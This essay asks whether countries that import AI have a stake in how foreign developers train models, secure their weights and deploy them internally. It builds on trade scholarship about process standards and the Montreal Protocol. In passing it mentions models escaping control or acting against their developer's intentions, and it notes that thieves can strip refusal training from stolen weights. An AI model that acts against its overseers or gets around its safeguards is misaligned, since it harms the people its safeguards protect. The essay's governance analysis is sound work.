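# Global harms from AI training and internal deployment, and whether they give importing countries a stake in how AI is developed abroad

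## The classic argument that production rules do not spread through trade

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in almost every other country use them. Their governments can decide what foreign developers may offer to their citizens, and on what terms. It is less obvious that they have a stake in what a developer does earlier, including how it trains a model, how well it protects the model's files, and what the model does inside the company's own network. Trade scholars asked the same kind of question about older industries, and usually answered that an importing country can shape the products it buys but has little control over how foreigners make them.

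The argument depends on the distinction between product standards and process standards. A product standard regulates the properties of a good as sold or used, such as a car's exhaust emissions. A process standard regulates how firms make a good, such as how much a steel mill may emit. A country's exhaust limit applies to every car sold there, including imports, while its mill limit applies only to mills on its own soil. *Trade, Politics, and the Environment* (McAusland 2007) distinguishes "tailpipe" from "smokestack" pollution in the same way. *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (Stewart 1993) classes limits on pesticide residues in food as product rules and limits on what a factory discharges into a river as process rules.

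### How strict product rules travel

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade often spreads stricter rules from a large market to its trading partners. This is called trading up, or the California effect. In the early 1990s, many critics of free trade had expected it to lower standards instead, as countries loosened their rules to compete for investment.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains how strict product rules can spread through trade. When a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, foreign manufacturers have to redesign their goods to sell there. Once they have paid for the redesign, it is cheaper to build one version for every market than to run two production lines. They would also benefit if rivals at home who never export had to meet the same rule, so they ask their own government to adopt it, often in alliance with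 environmental groups that want it for other reasons. The exporters' commercial interest is enough to drive this process, so nobody involved has to care about the foreign regulator's goals.

Cars are the standard example of product rules spreading through trade. Canada tightened its exhaust limits in response to changes in California and then in the United States as a whole, according to one of the studies that Vogel and Kagan review. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a later statistical study by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, found evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their own limits when they export cars and car parts to places with stricter ones. Product rules can also fail to spread. When the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States lost an important export market but kept its own rules because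 complying was expensive. Market size also matters, and trade law has to allow the stricter country to turn the goods away.

By Vogel and Kagan's account, *Trading Up* already acknowledged that the California effect may apply mainly to product rules, since these directly affect health and the environment in the country where people consume the good. The mechanism does not work for the many environmental laws that regulate factories. A steelmaker can sell into a strict market without changing its furnaces, so it never pays for the conversion that would make it want the strict rule at home. The lawyer Peter Swire's *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996) went further, concluding that Vogel's analysis fits only a small subset of environmental laws.

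### Why Europe agreed on products and stalled on processes

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew the same distinction in *A New Social Contract?* (1996), while trying to explain why the members of the European Union had agreed on high common standards for products but their common standards for production lagged.

His explanation starts from the Union's treaty, which forbade members to restrict imports from each other except to protect, among other things, the health and life of humans, animals or plants. A country with a strict safety rule could therefore keep out products that broke it. If the members failed to agree on a common rule, the European market for that product stayed split, and they all lost by it. Rich countries preferred a high common standard and poor countries a low one, but each side would rather accept the other's standard than have no common standard. Game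 theorists call this situation a Battle of the Sexes. Bargaining in it is awkward but usually ends in a deal.

Strict countries could not make the same threat over process rules. Scharpf points out that steel from a furnace that pours out sulphur dioxide is indistinguishable from steel made with costly emission controls. Because the emissions do not affect the steel itself, the health exception did not apply, and no other clause of the treaty allowed a country to exclude or tax the steel. A country with lax rules for its mills therefore lost no sales by refusing to tighten them.

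Poorer members often had good reason to refuse common standards. An hour of industrial labour in Portugal cost about a sixth of what it cost in Germany in 1993, and Portuguese firms needed low costs to make up for low productivity. Rules as strict as Germany's would have ruined many of them. A uniformly low standard did not appeal to the poorer members either, because it would have freed their more productive northern competitors from expensive rules. Their best outcome was no agreement, which the rich countries also preferred to a low common standard. Scharpf therefore expected the status quo to continue. A later study by Jonathan Golub, which Vogel and Kagan summarise, fits that forecast. It found that European standards for sulphur dioxide, large industrial plants, waste disposal and many other matters often just codified what most members were already doing.

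### Where the harm falls

Neither Scharpf nor Vogel makes quite the claim that people often draw from this literature, that process rules fail to spread because pollution from production harms only the producing country.

Scharpf makes no claim about where the smoke goes. The argument depends on the properties of steel and the wording of a treaty, so it would hold even if all the sulphur dioxide drifted over the border. In a paper from the following year, *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*, Scharpf (1997) even remarks in passing that highly industrialised countries contribute more to global pollution than less developed ones do. Vogel and Kagan come closer to a claim about where harm falls, because they explain the limit by saying that product rules protect people in the consuming country. They do not say that production harms people elsewhere, though a reader could easily infer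 it. Swire treats pollution that crosses state lines as a separate issue and a separate reason for national regulation.

McAusland does explicitly assume that all pollution is purely local, whether it comes from exhausts or chimneys. She makes this simplification to keep the algebra manageable and does not present it as a finding about the world. The one-line version of the argument seems to be a later gloss that combines Vogel's remark about the consuming country with an assumption economists find convenient. It is still worth taking seriously because it gives a reason, missing from the original arguments, why an importing country would not even want to regulate foreign production.

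### The argument in four premises

With the gloss included, the classic argument goes like this:

1. Harm from using a good falls on the importing country, which therefore has a reason to regulate the good.
2. Harm from producing a good stays where production is, so the importing country has no such reason to regulate production.
3. The importing country can turn away a bad product at the border, but a production method leaves no trace in the good.
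4. Strict production rules raise costs for domestic firms alone.

The conclusion is that process rules stay in the country that adopts them, or weaken under competition from countries that have not.

Pollution that crosses borders is a well-known exception to the premise that production harm stays at home. Governments also sometimes object to harm outside their own territory, so it is also wrong to assume that they care only about harm at home. The United States once banned tuna from Mexican boats whose crews did not follow American limits on killing dolphins. The European Community restricted furs according to how trappers caught the animals. Both were objecting to practices that took place abroad and did not physically harm their own consumers.

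Those two bans also bear on the border premise, which has a physical part and a legal part. The physical part is that an inspector cannot tell from a tin of tuna how the crew set the nets. An importing country can partly get round this by demanding records, though checking a foreign factory is much harder than checking a shipment. The legal part is that, whatever the records show, trade law may forbid a country to exclude goods because of how they were made. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty of the time, ruled against the American tuna ban. Two years later, Stewart thought that bans and special duties aimed at foreign process standards were probably illegal. The European fur measure had more success. It led Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States to tighten their rules, though the change cost the United States relatively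 little. So the border premise usually holds, but it has at least one exception.

McAusland's model shows how the cost premise works. A government sets a cap, *e*, on the emissions an industry may release per unit of output. Cleaner production uses up some of the industry's capacity *X*, so output, *Q = f(e)X*, falls as the cap tightens. Tightening the cap by one per cent cuts output by σ per cent, and raising the price by one per cent cuts demand by ε per cent, where ε is greater than one. In a closed economy, the smaller output raises the price by σ/ε per cent, so customers bear part of the burden and producers lose σ(ε − 1)/ε per cent of their return on capacity. In a small economy open to trade, producers sell at a world price that the cap does not affect, so they lose the full σ per cent.

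If σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, tightening the cap by ten per cent costs producers roughly 2.5 per cent of their return with closed borders and 5 per cent with open ones. Trade therefore gives the industry more reason to fight the rule. By contrast, open borders make exhaust limits less burdensome for domestic firms, because imported cars have to meet the limit too and domestic firms can still sell cars abroad that do not meet it.

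It is less clear how much the cost premise matters in practice. The empirical studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that environmental rules had little influence on where firms set up, largely because compliance is a modest part of most firms' costs. Urban air in China, Brazil and Mexico improved in the same decades that trade and investment opened up, whereas a race to the bottom should have made it dirtier. Stewart thought strict rules could hurt American firms but conceded that most studies had failed to show a strong link. Even so, opponents of a rule can win political arguments by pointing to a small cost. In his 1997 paper, Scharpf describes lost competitiveness as a practically unbeatable "killer argument" against any country that proposes to tighten its process rules alone, even where no race to the bottom follows. Studies of where firms locate would miss this effect because they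 cannot measure rules that governments were too worried to pass.

The classic argument concludes that production rules stay local or weaken, and "stay local" has better support. Holzinger and Knill (2004) fault the race-to-the-bottom theory for failing to separate product from process standards, since product standards are more likely to rise than to fall. But there is also evidence against "stay local". The political scientist Brian Greenhill and co-authors studied collective labour rights, which concern how firms make goods and do not change the goods themselves. They found that a country's labour rights depend less on how much it trades than on how well its trading partners protect such rights. If that is right, some process norms do spread through trade, and the classic argument describes a tendency that other forces can outweigh.

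The claim that production harm stays at home concerns whether an importing country has a reason to care how goods are made abroad. The claim about the border concerns whether it could do anything about it, and the claim about cost concerns who pays for strict rules. Showing that production harms people abroad refutes only the first claim.

Money laundering is a real case of this. Beth Simmons, in a chapter of Vogel and Kagan's volume, describes how lax rules in small jurisdictions hurt the large financial centres, which had good reason to want stricter ones. The small jurisdictions had no commercial reason to tighten their rules, and may have profited from keeping them lax. The rules did tighten, because the large centres pushed for it through international institutions and not because of market forces.

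### The stages of frontier AI development

Applying any of this to AI requires knowing what counts as production. Making a frontier model has roughly four stages.

The first is training, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text, code and other data through a large cluster of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further on tasks and feedback so that it follows instructions. This produces the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

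In internal evaluation, the developer's staff test how well the model performs and whether it does what they intended. They also look for hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks, which could cause severe harm if someone misused them or the model escaped control. They often test the model with fewer safeguards than the released version will have, to learn what it can do unrestricted.

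Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it. Employees may have it write software, run experiments or help build its successor, and sometimes give it wide access to the company's systems. This can go on for weeks or months before outsiders see the model, and the developer may never put it on the market.

At release, the developer makes the model available to others. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

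Training, internal evaluation and internal deployment are the AI counterpart of the steel mill, and all three can take place before any sale. These stages can overlap, since developers test unfinished versions during training and keep using and testing a model internally after its release. The important distinction for the classic argument is between work inside the company and what it offers to customers. For example, a requirement that a released model refuse to help build weapons is a product standard, while a requirement that the developer protect the model's weights from theft during training is a process standard.

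Scharpf's steel comparison fits AI rules on security, staff vetting or the supervision of models in internal use better than it fits rules on training data. If a rule required developers to leave certain dangerous material out of the training data, a tester abroad might be able to detect the gap in the finished model. But two developers could release models that behave identically even if one had guarded its weights heavily and the other had left them nearly open to theft, and a foreign regulator could not tell which was which by questioning the models.

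## When harm from production crosses borders

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the activity that causes it. For trade, the important distinction is how far the harm travels. A local externality stays inside the producing country. A transboundary externality reaches particular other countries, usually those downwind or downstream. A global externality can reach any country, wherever the activity takes place. The classic argument assumes that harm from production stays in the producing country, which is true only of local externalities.

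Soot from a steel mill is a clear example of local harm, because it settles on the town around the mill and people in the country that buys the steel breathe none of it. Acid rain crosses borders, because sulphur from a power station can drift a long way before it comes down. According to Stewart, Britain left the sulphur from its power stations uncontrolled for many years because most of the damage happened in Scandinavia and elsewhere. The damage also depends on where the acid lands, since some soils neutralise it better than others.

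Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and cleaning solvents, cause global harm. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which lets more cancer-causing ultraviolet light reach the ground. Carbon dioxide also causes global harm. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from one country warms the planet as much as a tonne from any other. A global externality still harms some countries more than others, but no country can count on avoiding it.

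These labels describe harms, and one source can cause several kinds. A coal plant, for example, emits soot, sulphur and carbon dioxide together. In *Globalization and the Environment*, a survey of the economics of trade and pollution, Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) class sulphur oxides as "local" because they mainly damage health in the region that emits them. This is compatible with acid rain in Norway, since a region can straddle a border and the share of a pollutant that travels may still be enough to harm a neighbour.

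A rule about products can address a global harm, just as a rule about factories can address a local one. The CFCs in a refrigerator escape where its owner uses or scraps it, but they thin the ozone layer over everyone. McAusland's model assumes purely local pollution, but she lists CFCs from home refrigerators and aerosols among her examples of consumption pollution.

### Lost sales and moral objections

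Governments complain about foreign production for reasons other than physical harm, and two of these are easy to mistake for it.

One harm is lost competitiveness. A foreign mill with lax rules can undercut a domestic mill with strict ones, and the domestic mill may close. Its workers suffer a real loss, but the loss reaches them through prices, as it would if the foreign mill had cheaper labour or better machines. Stewart argues that such losses do not justify common standards, because countries differ in how much pollution their land and water can absorb and in how much their citizens will give up for a cleaner environment. Britain's short, fast rivers carry away waste that would do more damage in the slower rivers of Germany or France. A British official, whom Stewart quotes from Vogel, asked why British industry should not profit from its rivers as Italy profits from its sunshine. If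 the waste stays in British waters, it probably does Germans no physical harm.

However, lost sales can lead indirectly to physical harm. If a strict rule at home pushes production abroad and the pollutant crosses borders, some of the harm comes back. Economists call this shift in pollution "leakage". *Pollution Havens* (Feddersen, 2013) quotes a federation of European glass manufacturers that warned in 2011 of new capacity just outside the European Union, in Belarus, Ukraine, Russia and northern Africa. When Germany decided the same year to close its nuclear power stations, Poland's prime minister welcomed the news because it would put coal power back on the agenda.

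Using data from 49 countries, Feddersen found that manufacturing is larger where firms have easy access to markets with strict environmental rules. We would expect this if some dirty production moved to nearby countries, though he measured manufacturers' value added, not their emissions. The amount of leakage is very uncertain. He reports that peer-reviewed simulations of the same climate agreements put carbon leakage between below zero and over 100 per cent. Above 100 per cent, a strict rule would raise world emissions.

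The other complaint is moral. Many people far from the tropics are distressed when a country lets its rainforest disappear, even if they never expect to visit it. Stewart counts this distress as an externality, alongside British sulphur, because in both cases the producing government ignores harm to foreigners. The grouping makes sense for explaining why national standards are too low, which is his purpose, but it is less helpful for deciding what one country may fairly ask of another. Acid damages a Swedish lake whatever Swedes think of British power stations, whereas the distress depends entirely on the observers' values, and people can object to almost anything. The distinction is not perfect, since losing a forest can also cause material harm by releasing carbon and destroying plants that would have yielded medicines.

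Real disputes often mix these motives. The American ban on Mexican tuna was meant to protect dolphins but also, according to Stewart, to remove the disadvantage of American fleets that had to follow stricter rules. A government that wants to shelter an industry has an incentive to say its complaint is about harm.

### What a country ignores when the harm is elsewhere

A simple model shows how physical harm abroad changes a government's choices. Suppose a government decides how much precaution, *x*, a risky industry in its country must take, on a scale from 0 to 10. Precaution costs *x*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The expected harm worldwide is 100 − 10*x*. These numbers are illustrative.

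The domestic share, *s*, is the fraction of the expected harm that falls inside the producing country. A government that counts only its own country's losses picks the *x* that minimises

*x*²/2 + *s*(100 − 10*x*).

A small increase in precaution costs the country *x* per unit and saves it 10*s* per unit, so the government stops at *x* = 10*s*. If it counted harm to everyone, it would continue to *x* = 10.

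| Domestic share *s* | Precaution chosen | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Net cost to the producing country of moving to *x* = 10 | Saving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 28.125 | 56.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 40.5 | 81 |

When *s* is 1, as the classic argument assumes, the country's interest and the world's coincide, and foreigners have no physical reason to interfere.

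When *s* is 0.25, the government chooses *x* = 2.5. That leaves an expected harm of 75, of which 18.75 falls at home and 56.25 abroad. Moving to *x* = 10 would raise the cost of precaution from 3.125 to 50, an increase of 46.875. The country would get back the 18.75 of harm it no longer suffers, so its net cost would be 28.125. People elsewhere would be better off by 56.25. The world as a whole would gain, but the one government able to make the change would lose by it. (The saving abroad is exactly twice the net cost in every row of the table. That ratio comes from the shapes chosen for cost and harm, and nothing general hangs on it.)

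The producing country loses little from the early steps. Raising *x* from 2.5 to 3.5 leaves it only 0.5 worse off on balance and spares other countries 7.5. The last step, from 9 to 10, leaves it 7 worse off and spares others the same 7.5. Foreign governments should therefore find it much easier to obtain a modest tightening than the full amount of precaution that would be best for the world.

They could also pay for it. Any sum between 28.125 and 56.25 would leave both sides better off than at *x* = 2.5. Stewart defends payments of this kind from rich countries to poor ones, and thinks it is wrong to dismiss them as bribes. But if the harm abroad falls equally on 25 countries, each would gain only 2.25 from the change, so none would pay 28.125 alone. At least 13 would have to share the payment, and the other 12 could benefit without paying.

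When harm is global, each country is usually both a producer and a victim. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and the harm from each one's industry spreads evenly over all ten. Each government has a domestic share of 0.1 and chooses *x* = 1. Counting its own precaution and its share of everyone's harm, each country bears a total burden of 90.5. If all ten moved to *x* = 10, each would bear only 50. But a country that moved alone would be 40.5 worse off, and a country that stayed at *x* = 1 while the other nine moved would bear just 9.5. Every country would therefore gain from an agreement that all ten joined, but each would gain more by staying out while the others joined.

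British sulphur was different because the wind carried most of the damage one way. A treaty requiring everyone to cut sulphur would have helped Britain less than Scandinavia, so Britain had little reason to want one. A global harm can therefore be easier to negotiate over than a transboundary one, even though more countries have to agree.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the producing government looks after its own citizens, which Stewart doubts. Governments that are corrupt, incompetent or too close to the industries they regulate may require too little precaution even when all the harm falls at home. A weak rule abroad is therefore poor evidence that *s* is low, since it could equally reflect bad government or rivers that can absorb the waste.

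The model also leaves out who buys the industry's goods, which is realistic for sulphur. Swedish lakes turned acid whether or not Swedes bought British exports. Stewart notes that externalities of this kind would exist even without trade, although economic growth from trade might make them worse. Being harmed gives a country an interest in foreign production, and being a customer gives it the power to refuse the goods, but a country can have either without the other.

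### What the economists had already conceded

Stewart, writing in 1993, opposed common standards for production processes as a cure for lost competitiveness but favoured them for especially serious cross-border harms. He thought the main trade treaty was right to rule out bans and duties based only on a difference in standards, since such measures invite protectionism. But he considered trade restrictions justified to the extent that they target transboundary pollution or damage to the global commons, meaning shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere, and that a substantial number of countries adopt them. Broad adoption matters because a country acting alone may be trying to protect its own industry.

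Copeland and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey, separating greenhouse gases from pollutants that mainly affect the region around the source. They describe a large and active literature on using trade policy to change environmental outcomes abroad, for instance to limit carbon leakage or deforestation. But they start from the principle that governments do best by using environmental policy for environmental problems and trade policy for trade problems, which means using trade policy to reduce pollution only when nothing better is available. A tariff on steel, for example, is a clumsy way to control pollution from a foreign furnace, and a government uses it only because it cannot regulate the furnace itself.

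A government may have good reason to worry about foreign pollution, and some means of limiting it, and still not act. Governments have had an interest in foreign carbon emissions for decades, yet their trade policy has encouraged them. Copeland, Shapiro and a third coauthor describe Shapiro's finding that almost every country sets lower tariffs and other trade barriers on carbon-intensive goods than on clean ones. This amounts to a subsidy of roughly 85 to 120 dollars for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in making them. The most likely explanation is lobbying by manufacturers, who want cheap imported materials such as steel, which are dirtier to make than finished goods. In Shapiro's simulation, applying the same barrier to all goods from a given trading partner would cut world carbon emissions by 3.6 per cent and slightly raise world income.

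### The ozone treaty and goods that leave no trace

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best test of what countries can do about a global production harm. A history from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, dates the theory that CFCs might damage ozone to 1974. Four years later, the United States banned them as propellants in non-essential aerosols without waiting for other countries. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987, and it came into force in 1989.

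Everyone involved must have known that the harm crossed borders. The protocol's preamble, reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), refers to "world-wide emissions" and to controlling their global total. As in the ten-country example, the danger was that a country could stay out of the protocol, enjoy the protection that others paid for, and sell cheaper goods made with the old chemicals.

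The negotiators answered with restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. The current text of these, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), deals with three kinds of trade:

- **The chemicals themselves.** Members had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals, CFCs and the fire-fighting gases called halons, from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
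- **Goods containing the chemicals.** Members were to draw up a list of such goods and, unless they objected to it, stop importing them from non-members. UNEP's *Annex D* is that list, and it includes car air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards.
- **Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.** Members had until 1 January 1994 to decide whether a ban or restriction on these was feasible, and only then would they draw up a list.

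The article also lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the controls. A non-member could therefore avoid the bans by complying, without joining.

The last category is a pure process standard. A typical case is a circuit board that a factory has washed in CFC solvent. The solvent evaporates and damages the ozone layer, but the board contains no CFCs when it reaches the border. As with Scharpf's steel, the harm comes from how the product is made, but here the importing countries are harmed too.

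On 19 November 1993, the parties declared that a ban or restriction on such goods was "not feasible" under the treaty "at this stage", and asked their expert panel to look at the issue again at regular intervals (UNEP, *Decision V/17*). InforMEA's *Decision V/17* (1993), a record from the United Nations portal for environmental treaties, gives that date and still lists the decision as active. No later title in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, an index of the parties' decisions on the subject, announces such a ban.

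The panel had given its reasons that July in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). Customs officers would have to find traces of the chemicals in the goods or inspect the factories, and inspection would work only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated. Some goods keep a residue, and laboratory equipment could detect CFCs at a few parts per billion. But there was no agreed test or threshold for deciding that a product was "made with" the chemicals, and testing might destroy the product. Parts cleaned with solvents would retain little or no residue. Officials also could not narrow the search, because virtually every traded product might contain a component made with a controlled chemical.

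The panel also doubted that a ban would achieve much. Nearly every country with significant manufacturing of this kind had already joined the treaty. Under its procedures, a ban could not have taken effect until almost three years after developed countries' deadline for ending halon production, and some months after their deadline for CFCs. Countries still outside the treaty already faced the bans on the chemicals and on goods containing them.

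The record supports two explanations for the decision, either of which might have been enough alone. Detection was a serious obstacle, and the global reach of the harm did not make detection easier. The parties also had little left to gain. The decision therefore does not prove that a country can have a strong interest in a foreign production process and still have no power over it.

One national rule also shows that restricting products "made with" CFCs was feasible in some cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), issued that January, banned the sale of certain nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs". A regulator with a limited list of products and authority over the sellers has a much easier job than customs officers who must treat every import as suspect.

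The treaty's other trade rules seem to have worked. In a 1996 study, Duncan Brack concluded that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting ozone depletion. It is hard to say how much of the credit they deserve because, as Stewart points out, the treaty combined trade sanctions against outsiders with payments to help poorer members give up the chemicals. He expected later agreements on global harms to need both.

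The trade rules gave members some influence even over the circuit-board factory, because they could refuse to sell it the solvent even though they could not tell how it had cleaned its boards. By 1993 most countries that made such goods had also joined the treaty and were bound to phase out the chemicals. An importing country would be in a much weaker position if the producer belonged to no agreement, the product carried no trace of how it was made, and the producer needed nothing that the importer could withhold. It would suffer the same harm and have the same reason to object, but to ban the product it would have to prove how the product was made, which it could not observe.

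## Theft of model weights

Poor security around a model's weights leaves no trace in the service customers use, just as CFC solvent left no trace in the circuit boards it was used to clean. Poor security can still harm those customers, and people who have never used the model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere and choose whom to attack with it.

### From a training cluster to a victim abroad

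A model's weights are at risk of theft as soon as training has made them valuable. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and also took huge amounts of data and accumulated expertise. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of all this and avoids nearly all of the cost. To run the model, the thief also needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, meaning the structure of calculations that the weights fit into. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and put the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

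A thief who has the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can screen their requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. These measures run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Other safeguards are part of the model itself, mainly training that makes it refuse harmful requests. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, people who hold a model's weights can often undo this training easily. The institute was discussing open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a stolen model has the same weakness, and the developer has no way to recall it.

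The thief can then use the model, sell it or publish it. A gang in one country could use a stolen model trained in California to break into hospitals in another country. This could happen even if the developer had never sold the model to anyone and people in the hospitals' country had never had access to it.

### Why testing before release does little about theft

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act against its developer's intentions. Many developers' safety policies centred on testing a model before its release. METR thinks this approach makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and children's toys.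 It compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before anyone puts them to use.

Testing a model before release cannot show how well the company guards the weights, so a model could pass every test and still be easy to steal.

METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than later stages. A developer can stop outsiders from misusing a public service by shutting it down, but stopping training does not prevent the theft of weights it has already produced.

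METR still considers testing before release useful and probably necessary. It also wants developers to test how dangerous a model is before their staff use it widely, and to secure their existing weights before they build anything more powerful.

Testing can create models that are more dangerous if stolen. Developers use versions without safeguards in internal evaluations, and they sometimes train versions further on hazardous material such as biological data. A thief who took either kind would not have to remove the safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security, lists both among the internal models that may need extra protection.

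Unreleased models are also attractive to thieves because they are often the most capable. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, published by the think tank IAPS, notes that systems still in internal use may be well ahead of public models in hacking, biology and AI research, which makes them a "prime target" for theft by groups including foreign states. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

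Some valuable models may never reach the market. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once models can automate AI research, developers will earn more by using them for research than by serving customers. Foreign states would then have strong reasons to steal the models, or to stop their rivals from having them.

### How well developers guard their weights

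RAND's report set out five security levels, which the industry now widely uses as a yardstick. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
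|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
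| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers |

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the size of the files. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the hardware let out one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, even for a thief who had beaten every other defence. The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether developers could tolerate them. They also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

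In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, from March 2026, is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They describe the attackers it must stop as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would disconnect the network used for training and internal deployment from all outside networks, and physically limit how much data could leave the part that holds the weights. Developers might then be unable to spread one training run over several distant sites.

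*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states, though this is the author's judgement and not the result of an inspection. The essay says Anthropic has some measures close to SL4, but lists several lapses at the company in spring 2026. In the most serious, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Unauthorised use differs from theft of the weights because the developer can cut off access once it notices.

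Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The public record is probably incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

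### Two security breaches in October 2026

Two cases at leading developers came to light in October 2026, and neither showed that anyone had taken weights.

OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in one of its conference rooms. The FBI arrested an engineer whom authorities accuse of planting it to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

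Someone who records a conversation can steal ideas, though not terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of the techniques that make models better. A thief would still need chips, data and time to train a model with such a technique, so the harm would come later than if weights were stolen and be harder to trace to the theft.

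In the other case, researchers at the security company Cathedral used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to get into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They reached internal messages, meeting notes and pay details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with its model, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had shut off the access the same day.

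Both cases are weak evidence about the security of model weights. Developers can guard their weights much more closely than their sales records or meeting rooms, and in both cases it was the company that said the weights were safe. The cases do show that determined people, inside or outside a company, can get at valuable information, and that AI has made some intrusions quick.

### Copying a model's behaviour

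Outsiders can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from another model, often through its public service, and uses them to train its own model. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks because it counts imitation as well as theft, but imitation and theft have different implications for an importing country.

A stolen copy has all the abilities of the original, whereas a distilled model, which is trained on the original's answers, may have only some of them, and its maker has to pay for the training. In summer 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, training on answers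 did not pass on the full ability, but stealing the weights would have.

Distillation also depends on access to the model's answers, so outsiders cannot easily distil a model they cannot use, and a developer can make distillation harder by limiting what customers may do. Weight theft is the better test of the classic argument because it can happen before the developer has offered the model to anyone.

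### Where the harm would fall

A thief with a stolen model can choose whom to harm, unlike a producer of CFCs, which thin the ozone layer over everyone. Criminals would probably target people with money and weak defences, while a government would be more likely to target its enemies. The domestic share of the harm, *s*, therefore depends on who the thief is. Nobody can estimate it from experience, because there is no publicly known case of an attack with stolen frontier weights. But few countries could be confident of escaping, so the harm is global in the sense that it can reach any country.

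The producing country has reasons to prevent theft that don't depend on concern for people abroad. If a hostile state steals a model, the country that built it loses a strategic asset and may be the first target. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes America's AI lead over China as narrow and important to the country's security, and warns that Beijing could catch up by stealing internal models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach RAND's top security level, also largely for the sake of American security.

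The model of precaution from the previous section can include this motive. Suppose that theft costs the producing country *k* units of strategic advantage for every unit of harm it causes worldwide. The government now minimises

*x*²/2 + (*s* + *k*)(100 − 10*x*),

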